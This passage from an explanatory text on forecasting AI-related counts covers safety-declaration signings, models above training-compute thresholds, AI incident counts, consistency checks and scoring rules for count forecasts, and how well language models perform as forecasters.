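The table counts xAI's single chapter as a refusal. It also treats every "No" alike, although some companies may not have received an invitation.

Next, suppose there is a 50% chance of another ceremony, and that nobody signs a joint declaration without one. The 50% is a judgement, not an estimate from data. The forecaster runs the recursion on the twelve probabilities, halves the probability of each count, and then adds 50 percentage points to the probability that no company signs. The last column below keeps each company's individual probability the same but treats the twelve companies as independent.

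| Companies signing | Uncertain ceremony | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 3.7% |
| One to three | 4.2% | 68.2% |
| Four to seven | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Eight or more | 4.3% | 0.1% |

The expected count is 2.75 in both columns, but the forecast with a ceremony gives only a 4% chance to the range around it.

The record also suggests that a 90% chance of signing was too high for the six-lab example, unless its roster included only labs that were already keen to sign. On average, the twelve companies have a 46% chance of signing at a ceremony. If each of the six labs had a 50% chance of signing at one, the probability that all six sign would fall from 16% to 0.5%, while the probability that none does would stay at about 52%. A forecaster can therefore estimate the chance that no lab signs by concentrating on whether there will be a ceremony, but estimating the chance that all six sign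 also requires estimating how many labs would attend and decline.

The forecast treats the companies as independent once a ceremony is certain, which is probably too simple. Google and Meta might both sign if the host is American and both stay away if the host is European. The forecaster could use a separate scenario for each host, but a single example of each gives little basis for the probabilities.

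The 50% chance of a ceremony is harder to check against past cases, because all three past counts come from standards that reached a signing date. Abandoned draft codes are easy to overlook because they leave no list of signatories. To estimate how often a proposed standard reaches a ceremony, the forecaster would need a list of proposals that includes those nobody signed.

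## Forecasting counts of models not yet built

The forecasts of failing grades and signatures began with a list of companies, but for some questions no such list exists. Nobody can name the models that will exceed a given amount of training compute by the end of 2028, because developers have not planned most of them yet. A forecaster therefore can't give each model a probability. They can instead estimate the quantities that limit the number of large models, such as the world's supply of AI chips, then draw a random value for each and calculate how many models would result. Repeating this many times gives a distribution for the count.

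Regulators need such counts because some rules apply only to models trained with compute above a threshold. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the US government's AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. Two detailed forecasts of how many models would pass such thresholds appeared five weeks apart in spring 2025.

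### From total compute to a number of models

The earlier forecast, by Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, has five steps:

1. Extrapolate the total compute used for AI, which they assume grows 4.1-fold a year.
2. Set aside 30% to 40% of it for training models, as opposed to running them.
3. Draw the share of this training budget that goes to the largest model, from a range of 5% to 50%.
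4. Divide the budget among models of different sizes. A slope fitted to data from 2017 to 2023 sets how much goes to models near the largest size and how much to smaller ones.
5. Count the models above the threshold, and repeat the procedure 1,000 times.

A simplified version shows what the third and fourth steps do. Suppose developers spread the training budget evenly over model sizes, so that models up to half the largest size get half of the budget, and models up to a tenth of the largest size get a tenth. The number of models in each size range is the compute spent there divided by the size. If C is the training budget, s is the largest model's share and T is the threshold, the largest model uses sC, and adding up all the sizes above T gives

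N = (1/s) × ln(sC/T).

The table applies this formula to a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Largest model's share | Training budget of 10²⁷ | Training budget of 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 32 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 15 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 8 |

With the smaller budget and a 5% share, the largest model uses only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so no model reaches the threshold. With a 50% share, the largest model passes it easily but leaves enough compute for at most five rivals to pass. Once the budget is large enough for many models to pass, a bigger share for the largest one always means fewer rivals. In the last column, the count varies fourfold across the range of shares that Kumar and Manning use.

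The top of that range looks high for recent years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research, training and inference (running finished models) together used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 40% of the world's AI compute went to training, a model that used half of that would take 20% of the total, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI's work.

The second column below gives Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals for the number of models above 10²⁶. The third gives the 90% range of a Poisson count with roughly the same middle, which allows for chance but not for shared drivers.

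| By the end of | Kumar and Manning | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| 2026 | 12 to 38 | 16 to 32 |
| 2028 | 45 to 148 | 72 to 103 |

For 2025 the two ranges are the same, so luck in individual projects could account for the full width of the forecast interval. By 2028 Kumar and Manning's interval is more than three times as wide as the Poisson range. An error in the growth rate compounds every year and affects every developer, so shared uncertainty matters more in longer-range forecasts. For the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵, their interval for the end of 2028 is 103 to 306.

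Kumar and Manning also ran their procedure on the years 2020 to 2023 and compared the results with the models that developers had trained. These retrodictions are weak evidence because the data used to set the allocation slope cover 2017 to 2023, which includes all four years. A bad match would have been a serious warning, but a good one mostly shows that the procedure can reproduce data used to set its parameters. The exercise also could not test the counts that matter most here. Nobody had trained a model above 10²⁶ by 2023, as far as is publicly known, and the first one above 10²⁵ came out only that year.

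### Epoch AI's six inputs

The second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), starts by estimating the compute of the year's largest model. It multiplies investment in the largest computing cluster, hardware performance per dollar, and the length of the training run. In the median scenario, investment grows about threefold a year, performance per dollar 1.3-fold, and training time by about 13%. Together these give 4.4-fold annual growth, close to the 4.6-fold growth in training compute that Epoch AI assumes.

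The other three inputs determine how the remaining models compare with the largest one. Epoch AI takes the historical distribution of model sizes, measured as fractions of the year's largest run, and adjusts it so that a chosen number of models are near the frontier (above 10% of the largest run's compute). It then draws a size from this distribution for each of the year's notable models and counts the models above the threshold. A model is *notable* if, for example, it set a record on a benchmark or has many users or citations.

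Three of the six inputs vary between scenarios.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the frontier, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| **Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027** | **about 10** | **about 30** | **about 80** |
| **Models above 10²⁶ by 2030** | **61** | **235** | **528** |

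In the median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so s is 20%. The simplified formula then gives 5 × ln(10) = 11.5 models within a factor of ten of the largest, which is close to Epoch AI's figure of 11 for 2030.

Kumar and Manning divide up a fixed budget, so a very large run automatically leaves less for the others. Epoch AI instead checked the totals afterwards. Its first median and aggressive scenarios implied more electricity demand in 2030 than seemed feasible, so it lowered investment in the largest cluster by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. Any simulation that draws models one at a time needs a check like this, because individually reasonable draws can add up to an impossible total.

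Epoch AI varied one input at a time from its lowest to highest value and recorded the change in the number of models above 10²⁶. The number of models near the frontier mattered most at first but hardly at all by 2030, because in every scenario the frontier is well past 10²⁶ after 2028. The total number of models and the distribution of their sizes mattered throughout. Using the distribution from one unusual year instead of another could double or halve the count. Hardware and training time mattered little, since their uncertainty spans a factor of only 3 to 10. Epoch AI says that investment in 2030 spans a factor of about 300, but its scenarios run from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of 33.

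The back-test is more convincing than Kumar and Manning's retrodictions because Epoch AI hid the later data from its model. With data up to 2022, the predicted number of new models in 2024 was off by 5 on average across the four highest thresholds. With data up to 2019, it was off by 8.5. But the back-test extrapolated training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware, so it did not test the whole method. Both tests also predicted the same year, 2024. An average error of 5 is also large relative to the median forecast for the start of 2026, which was only 10 models above 10²⁶.

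### Inputs that move every model together

Both forecasts work like the scenario mixture, with each run of the simulation as one scenario. A higher value for investment or total compute raises the whole count, so the forecaster does not have to choose a ρ for models that do not exist yet.

Growth in total compute is one such shared input. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives only 2.6-fold for the latest year. Neither figure measures quite the same thing as Kumar and Manning's 4.1, since developers can also devote more of their chips to AI training or use them better. But if the budget grew 2.6-fold a year for two years instead of 4.1-fold, it would be 2.5 times smaller than expected. In the simplified formula,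 with a 20% share and an expected budget of 10²⁸, the count would drop from 15 to about 10.

Some inputs that a simulation draws separately may be linked in reality. Epoch AI notes that heavy investment might speed up hardware progress, and that faster hardware progress might shorten training runs because older chips become less attractive. It does not model either link. Suppose investment and price-performance are each uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction. The uncertainty in their product depends on how they are related:

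| Correlation between the two inputs (on a log scale) | Uncertainty in the product, either way |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | Factor of 2 |
| 0 | Factor of 2.7 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 3.3 |
| 1 | Factor of 4 |

Drawing the inputs independently makes the forecast too narrow if they rise and fall together, and too wide if one tends to offset the other.

Epoch AI's three scenarios go to the other extreme by setting all three varied inputs low together or high together. Epoch AI doesn't assign the scenarios probabilities, so the range of 10 to 80 can't be read as an 80% or 90% interval. The shaded 80% bands on its charts cover only the inputs that stay the same across scenarios. To get a distribution, the forecaster must add weights. Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios plausible extremes, which might justify 10% for each and 80% for the median. The expected count is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 80 = 33.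 With a Poisson count inside each scenario, the standard deviation is about 18, compared with less than 6 for a single Poisson count with a mean of 33.

### When a variant counts as a new model

Developers often release several products from one expensive training run, so the count depends on which products count as separate models. Epoch AI counts training runs. It counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but it counts GPT-4o as a separate model. The EU's guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them, treat a modified model as distinct if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

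Suppose ten base models pass the threshold, and each has three variants whose extra training used 5%, 20% and 40% of the original compute. Epoch AI's rule gives a count of 10, the EU's gives 20, and a rule that counts every released version gives 40.

Counting every version also makes the forecast more uncertain. If the number of base models is a Poisson count with a mean of 10, and each has four versions, the total has a mean of 40 and a variance of 4² × 10 = 160. A Poisson count of unrelated models with the same mean would have a variance of only 40.

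Counting companies gives a much smaller number. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP up to mid-2025, from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of them, so a change of plan at one company can change the count by several models.

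A question should also state the threshold as a number. If it referred to "the EU's threshold" and the European Commission raised that threshold, many models would drop out of the count at once. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite calls to do so.

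### The count so far

Only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). A September 2026 copy of a summary of Epoch AI's findings also lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. The count is therefore at most three, and it falls to two if xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3, because Epoch AI's rule would then treat them as one model.

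| | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI | Known from public estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 3 to 11 | about 10 | 2 or 3 |
| End of 2026 | 12 to 38 | about 30 (10 to 80) | No full count yet |

On this evidence, the count for 2025 was at or just below the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval and far below Epoch AI's median. Kumar and Manning also started from a higher count, with two models above 10²⁶ in April 2025, when Epoch AI's estimates supported counting only Grok-3.

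The public count is probably too low. Epoch AI's list leaves out most of the second half of 2025, and eight of its 33 models have no numerical estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correcting a modest error could move several others across the threshold. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, so it would pass 10²⁶ if its true compute were 1.6 times higher. Claude Opus 4 could fall below the threshold, since Epoch AI thinks its compute was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶.

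When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and five of the seven test estimates that Epoch AI published were too high. The inferred figures all depend on the same assumed relationship between scores and compute, so correcting it could move several models across the threshold together. Estimates in the wider database are no more precise. In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI describes "confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30.

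Even so, developers probably did train fewer very large models than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two causes, and both affected the leading labs together. One was a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would have used about half of them for three months. The other was the discovery that training an existing model to reason could improve it as much as a larger initial run, at far lower cost. GPT-5 used less initial training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, whereas earlier GPT models had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

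Developers released about as many notable models in 2025 as expected, so the overall number does not explain the shortfall in models known to be very large. Epoch AI's trend implied 88, and DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekanın güncel durumunu açıklayan 12 grafik*, a Turkish news report on that year's figures, gives 87 from industry and 7 from elsewhere.

Forecasters cannot score the 2026 figures until someone publishes a fuller count, but early signs point to the low end. If only three models had passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2025, another nine would have to pass during 2026 to reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch AI says that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, some developer should have reached 10²⁷, double Grok 4's compute, within about five months of Grok 4's release in July 2025. No such run was publicly known more than a year after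 the release, and You did not expect a new one until 2027. The answer to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about a first 10²⁷ model before June 2027 thus depends on whether his estimate is slightly too late.

Secrecy could produce the same evidence, because developers now publish fewer details of their training. A count could also miss models if it omits training done after the initial run. Transformer reports that the cost of this further training has become comparable to that of the initial run. A model that used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in each would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

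The forecasts for 10²⁵ have fared better so far. Epoch AI found roughly two new models a month above that threshold in 2024. Starting from 33 in mid-2025, the same pace would give about 117 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range of 103 to 306. The count would therefore fall within their range without any acceleration, whereas new models above 10²⁶ would have to appear at a much faster pace for the forecast at that threshold to be right.

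Epoch AI's median for the start of 2027 lies within Kumar and Manning's interval for the same date. But both forecasts extrapolate past growth in compute, so a chip shortage or a change in training methods would make both too high. Their agreement therefore gives a forecaster who averages them little reason to narrow the interval.

### Counting incidents

Questions about events have no list of units either. An example is how many serious AI incidents a public register will record next year. A Poisson distribution would be too narrow for this, because the forecaster is unsure of the yearly rate. If μ is the expected count and c is the uncertainty in the rate as a fraction of μ,

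Var(N) = μ + (cμ)².

The first term is the variance that would remain if the rate were known, and the second is the variance of the rate. If the expected count is 10 and the rate has a standard deviation of 50%, or 5, the variance of the count is 10 + 5² = 35.

If the rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible curve over the positive numbers, the count follows the *negative binomial* distribution. This plays the same part for open-ended counts that the beta-binomial plays for a fixed list. With k = 1/c², its probabilities are

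P(0) = [k/(k + μ)]^k and P(n) = P(n − 1) × [(k + n − 1)/n] × [μ/(k + μ)].

For the example, k is 4.

| Incidents in the year | Known rate (Poisson) | Rate uncertain by 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1.0% | 10.8% |
| 4 to 6 | 12.0% | 20.4% |
| 7 to 13 | 73.4% | 44.8% |
| 14 to 19 | 13.2% | 16.8% |
| 20 or more | 0.3% | 7.1% |

If incidents were known to occur at a rate of 10 a year, an agency that can investigate 19 a year would have about a 0.3% chance of being overwhelmed next year. With the rate this uncertain, the chance is 7%.

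Pairwise correlation is a poor guide to counts like these. If the ten expected incidents come from 1,000 AI systems with a 1% chance each, a variance of 35 requires a pairwise correlation of only 0.0025. Most people would round that to zero, so it is better to ask how uncertain the rate is.

Past counts can help answer that. Suppose a register recorded 4, 14, 9, 17 and 6 incidents in the last five years. The mean is 10 and the variance is 29.5, so c² = (29.5 − 10)/10² and c is about 44%. The forecaster should allow for any trend before calculating c. As with past test results, five years give only a rough estimate.

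The forecaster should also update the forecast during the year. If the register records six incidents in the first quarter, the estimated yearly rate rises from 10 to (k + 6)/(k/μ + 0.25) = 15.4, and the forecaster should expect 11.5 more incidents in the remaining nine months. If the rate were known to be 10, the forecaster would attribute the high first-quarter count to chance and expect only 7.5 more.

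If a new reporting law might raise the number of recorded incidents, the forecaster can create a scenario for each outcome of the law and use a negative binomial distribution for the count in each. The question also needs a rule for counting clusters of related incidents. If one faulty software update causes trouble at eight companies, the register might record one incident or eight, and counting all eight would add variance, just as counting every version of a model does.

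The negative binomial can also turn a published interval into a full distribution. With a mean of 24 and 27% uncertainty in the rate, it roughly matches Kumar and Manning's forecast interval of 12 to 38 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026. It gives about a 31% chance of fewer than 20 models and a 4% chance of 40 or more. A Poisson distribution with the same mean would give 18% and 0.2%.

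## Checking the forecast and scoring it

As soon as a forecaster has both individual probabilities and a count distribution, they can use simple arithmetic to check whether the two agree. Once the result is known, they can also score the forecast, although one count is little evidence of how well they judged the dependence between outcomes.

### Tests before the result

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the ten labs a 20% chance of failing, then writes down a probability for each possible number of failures without looking back at those figures.

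| Labs that fail | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 18% | 16% | 13% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The distribution's probabilities add up to 100%, but its mean is 2.76, while the individual probabilities of meeting the threshold add up to 2. The mean should equal that sum however the outcomes are correlated, because correlation does not affect the mean.

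A bettor could profit from the inconsistency. They would buy ten tickets from the forecaster, one for each lab, at 20 cents each. Each ticket pays $1 if its lab fails. They would then sell the forecaster a contract for $2.76 that pays $1 for every lab that fails. The payouts cancel however many labs fail, so the bettor keeps 76 cents.

In a forecast made of "at least k" probabilities, the probabilities must not rise as k rises. Their sum from k = 1 to n must also equal the mean count, because if three labs meet the threshold, exactly three of the statements "at least one", "at least two" and so on are true. The second rule catches errors even when some figures are missing.

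For example, suppose another forecaster also gives each lab a 20% chance of failing, and gives a 70% chance that at least one fails, 40% for at least three and 45% for at least five. The 45% is higher than the chance for at least three, and it exceeds the upper limit of 2/5 = 40%. Lowering it to 40% fixes both problems, but the forecast is still impossible. The chance of at least two failures cannot be below the 40% for at least three, and the chance of at least four cannot be below the 40% for at least five. The mean is therefore at least 0.7 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.3, which is more than the mean of 2 implied by the individual 20% chances.

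### Repairing a forecast that fails

Projection is a mechanical way to repair inconsistent forecasts by moving them to the nearest consistent figures. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a forecaster assigns a 40% chance to a candidate winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance to the same candidate winning by at least 5%. Projection changes both figures to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection makes the first forecast worse, because it was already right.

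Even in that second case, the pair's total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. Projection onto the set of all consistent forecasts never increases the total squared error over the linked questions, however they resolve. It can increase the error on individual questions, which matters if a decision depends on one of them.

Projection can also produce an implausible forecast. If the individual probabilities stay at 20%, the nearest consistent version of 70%, 40% and 45% is about 66%, 34% and 34%. The only distribution that fits gives a 34% chance of no failures, a 32% chance of one, a 34% chance of exactly five, and no chance of any other number. This distribution passes every test, but there is no plausible reason why five labs could fail but two could not.

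If the forecast for the count disagrees with the probabilities for individual labs, the forecaster should find out why. Perhaps they allowed for a hard test when estimating the count but forgot it when estimating each lab's chances. The individual probabilities are then too high, and the forecaster should rebuild both sets of figures from the same scenarios.

If no such reason turns up, the forecaster has to decide how much weight to give the individual probabilities and the direct count. The individual probabilities deserve more weight when most of the evidence concerns particular labs and the count was a quick impression. It is better to favor the direct count when there is a good record of past counts, or when something limits the total, such as a repair firm with only three places. An error of 5 points in the same direction on every lab is hard to notice when checking one lab at a time,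 but it shifts the expected count by half a lab.

Five of the 24 overall grades in the last three editions of the AI Safety Index were Fs, which would suggest about 1.9 Fs among nine companies. The company-by-company forecast gave 2.8. It used each company's latest score, which is more informative than the counts of Fs from three past editions, though low scores have been unstable.

A forecaster who trusts the individual figures can keep the general shape of the count forecast and shift its mean. This means multiplying the probability of each count k by θ^k, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The forecaster adjusts θ until the mean is right. For the first forecast above, θ is 0.858:

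| Labs that fail | None | One or two | Three or four | Five or more | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 2.76 |
| After | 29% | 39% | 20% | 13% | 2.00 |

A forecaster who trusts the count forecast can instead multiply every lab's odds by the same factor, chosen so that the probabilities add up to the count's mean. Suppose the forecasts for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta are 50%, 25% and 14%, which add up to 0.89, but the count forecast has a mean of 1.2. Multiplying the odds by 1.68 gives 63%, 36% and 21%. This method keeps every probability below 100%, whereas adding the same number of percentage points to each could push one above 100%.

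### How language models do on these tests

Many forecasters now use language models, which often answer related questions one at a time. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested several models from that year with ten checks. They measured each failure by the profit a bettor could guarantee, as in the example with the ten tickets. Two of the checks are the Boole–Fréchet limits for a pair of events. On questions from forecasting sites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the limits on "A and B" in 24% of cases and those on "A or B" in 48%. These figures count only violations at least as bad as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%.

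More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. Accuracy was most strongly linked to a check that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equals the chance of both. Across models, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Forecasters use the same rule to turn their answer to "what if lab A fails?" into a correlation. Checks on "A or B" barely predicted accuracy.

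Forcing a model to be consistent may not make it accurate. Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to remove the guaranteed profit, the models did better on the checks used for the adjustment but did not reliably become more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues tested a newer system, GPT-5.1 with web search, on questions from mid-2026. For each question they generated related ones, including sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. The probabilities in such a set should add up to 100%, but their sum was typically off by about 47 points. Violations of the "at least k" ordering were much smaller, averaging about 2 points per step. Anyone using a model to forecast a count should therefore ask for the whole distribution in one answer instead of asking about each count separately.

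They then compared ways to repair the forecasts.

| Repair | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| A model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts | −9.3% |
| Averaging ten runs of the same question | −6.6% |
| Projection | −2.8% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its own forecasts consistent | +4.0% |

The last method removed every inconsistency and made the forecasts less accurate. The trained model's gain did not come from consistency either. Without any training for consistency, it improved the Brier score by 9.7%, and when it saw only repeated runs of one question it still improved the score by 8.9%. Without the written reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%. An inconsistency is therefore a good reason to look at the reasoning again, but removing it is no substitute for doing so. (The difference between the trained model and the ten-run average could also be due to chance.)

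Consistency is a weaker requirement than judging dependence correctly. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested dependence more directly. Half of its 1,000 questions asked for the chance of each combination of two events, such as the first happening without the second. The models were significantly worse at these. With combined questions included, the best model, GPT-4o, had a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.076 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting competitions.

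The superforecasters never saw the combined questions, so Karger and colleagues filled in their answers by multiplying their probabilities for the single events, as if the events were independent. These answers beat the models' forecasts, but that doesn't show that independence is a safe assumption for AI labs. The superforecasters were also better on single events, and a benchmark that pairs questions from the same website or database will include many pairs that are barely related, for which multiplication is nearly right.

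More recent comparisons concern single events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the October 2025 version of ForecastBench as 500 yes/no questions a round, and lists the lack of full probability distributions as a limitation. The best model then scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, after adjusting for question difficulty. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by mid-2026 the best AI forecasters and the best humans were too close to separate clearly. That progress makes models more useful for estimating the individual probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge how ten labs' outcomes depend on one another.

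### Why a crowd can share one error

Averaging forecasts cancels errors that differ between forecasters and leaves the errors they have in common. The formula is the same as for labs. If each of m forecasters has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation r, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ × √{[1 + (m − 1)r]/m}.

As m grows, this approaches σ√r instead of zero.

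Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 language models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They averaged each model's errors on each question and found that two models' averages had a correlation of 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated that figure, and methods that limit their influence gave 0.64 to 0.67. The next table applies the formula to these correlations.

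| Correlation between errors | Error removed by averaging 5 forecasters | 15 forecasters | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 74% | Up to 100% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| 0.83 | 7% | 8% | 9% |

Averaging 30 answers from the same model helped even less. It typically reduced the error by 1.7%, whereas independent answers with no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Letting copies of a model debate reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but hardly changed the error they shared. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6%, though no mixture beat the most accurate model.

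These were small open-weight models, and estimating a quantity is different from forecasting an event. Yuan and colleagues found a larger benefit from ten runs of GPT-5.1, so the amount of shared error seems to vary with the task. The small-model study also can't show where the shared error comes from. The models may have learned from similar text, or the questions may mislead everyone in the same way.

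Human forecasters can share errors too, for example if none of them has heard about a bill that would raise the pass mark. Their disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose 15 forecasters estimate the expected number of failures, each with a typical error of one lab, and the correlation between their errors is 0.65. Their estimates would typically lie about 0.6 labs from the group's average, but that average would be off by about 0.8 labs. A forecaster who uses the spread of opinions as the measure of uncertainty will therefore make the count forecast too narrow. The forecast should include the possibility that the whole group is wrong as another shared driver.

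Agreement between AI forecasters needs the same caution. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI systems for the probability that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. AI forecasting systems usually consist of a leading language model and a program that guides its research. If two of them rely on similar models and read the same web pages, the second forecast adds little information to the first.

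### Two scores for a count

Scoring the ten labs one at a time cannot show whether a forecaster judged the dependence between them well. The independent forecast and the beta-binomial with ρ = 0.3 both give each lab a 20% chance of failing, so they get the same Brier score on every lab whatever the outcome. Telling the two forecasts apart requires scoring the probabilities they give for the number of labs that fail.

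The *log score* uses only the probability given to the count that occurred:

log score = −ln P(S = actual count).

Lower is better. A forecast that gave the actual count 100% scores 0, and one that ruled it out gets an infinite penalty.

The *ranked probability score* also considers how far the forecast was from the result. It adds up the Brier scores for all the "at least k" questions:

RPS = Σ [P(S ≥ k) − oₖ]², for k from 1 to n,

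where oₖ is 1 if at least k labs met the threshold and 0 if not. For example, the independent forecast gives an 89% chance of at least one failure, 62% of at least two, 32% of at least three and 12% of at least four. If exactly two labs fail, its score is (1 − 0.89)² + (1 − 0.62)² + 0.32² + 0.12² plus some very small terms, or 0.27.

Under either score, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The table compares the two forecasts for three possible results.

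| Labs that fail | Probability: independent | Probability: beta-binomial | Log score: independent | Log score: beta-binomial | RPS: independent | RPS: beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 40% | 2.23 | 0.92 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
| Two | 30% | 11% | 1.20 | 2.17 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Eight | 0.007% | 2.2% | 9.52 | 3.82 | 5.31 | 4.80 |

The beta-binomial does better on both scores if no lab fails or if eight do, and the independent forecast does better if two fail. The two scores differ most if eight fail. The beta-binomial gave that result about 300 times as much probability as the independent forecast did, so its log score is much better. Its ranked probability score is only slightly better, because both forecasts put most of their probability far below eight.

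The ranked probability score penalizes a near miss less than a wide one. Suppose four labs fail, and one forecaster had split all the probability evenly between two and three failures, another between nine and ten. Both get an infinite log score, but their ranked probability scores are 1.25 and 5.25. A forecaster who mainly wants the middle of the distribution to be right can use the ranked probability score. The log score is better for the ministry that needs to know the risk of an extreme count, as long as the forecast gives no possible count a probability of zero.

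### Why one round teaches little

The independent forecast scores better under either rule whenever one to four labs fail. That happens 44% of the time even if the beta-binomial is exactly right, so a single round is only slightly better than a coin toss at showing that the labs' outcomes were linked. If the labs are independent, the beta-binomial scores better only 14% of the time.

Log scores from separate rounds can be added, and the difference between two totals shows how strongly the results favour one forecast over the other. In the invented record, 1, 0, 5, 2, 0 and 4 labs failed in six years. If the same two forecasts were used every year, the independent one would have a total log score of 13.0 and the beta-binomial 11.5. The difference before rounding is 1.57, so the record is about five times as likely under the beta-binomial (e^1.57 = 4.8). Most of the evidence about dependence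 comes from rare, extreme rounds. Two failures in a seventh year would lower the ratio from 4.8 to 1.8, whereas eight would raise it to about 1,400.

One round is also poor evidence about the individual probabilities. The share of labs that fail has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. For independent outcomes, it would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. The effective number of independent outcomes is therefore

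n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Fortuna and Bertalanič, who use the formula for teams of models, credit it to Kish (1965). For ten labs with ρ = 0.3, it gives n_eff = 10/3.7 = 2.7, so the ten results carry about as much information on the average failure rate as 2.7 independent ones. Adding labs hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. Adding rounds helps if each has its own test and its own shared drivers, but matching 100 independent outcomes would take 37 rounds of ten labs.

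Correlated outcomes can make *calibration charts* misleading. These charts group forecasts by their stated probability and show how often the events in each group happened. Events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of the ten labs a 20% chance of failure, and the beta-binomial accurately describes their dependence. The chart then has a 40% chance of showing a failure rate of 0% and a 16% chance of showing 50% or more. Someone who assumes independence would put the chance of five or more failures at only 3%, so after seeing that many, they might wrongly conclude that the forecaster was badly overconfident about the labs' safety.

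A bad forecast can just as easily look good. A forecaster who wrongly gave each lab a 2% chance of failing would look well calibrated in the 40% of rounds when no lab fails.

The problem can be harder to see in a larger chart. With 100 forecasts of 20%, the standard error of the observed frequency is 4 percentage points if the outcomes are independent. If the forecasts come from ten separate rounds of ten linked labs, it is 7.7 points. To estimate the standard error from the data, the scorer should resample whole rounds instead of individual labs, so that linked outcomes stay together.

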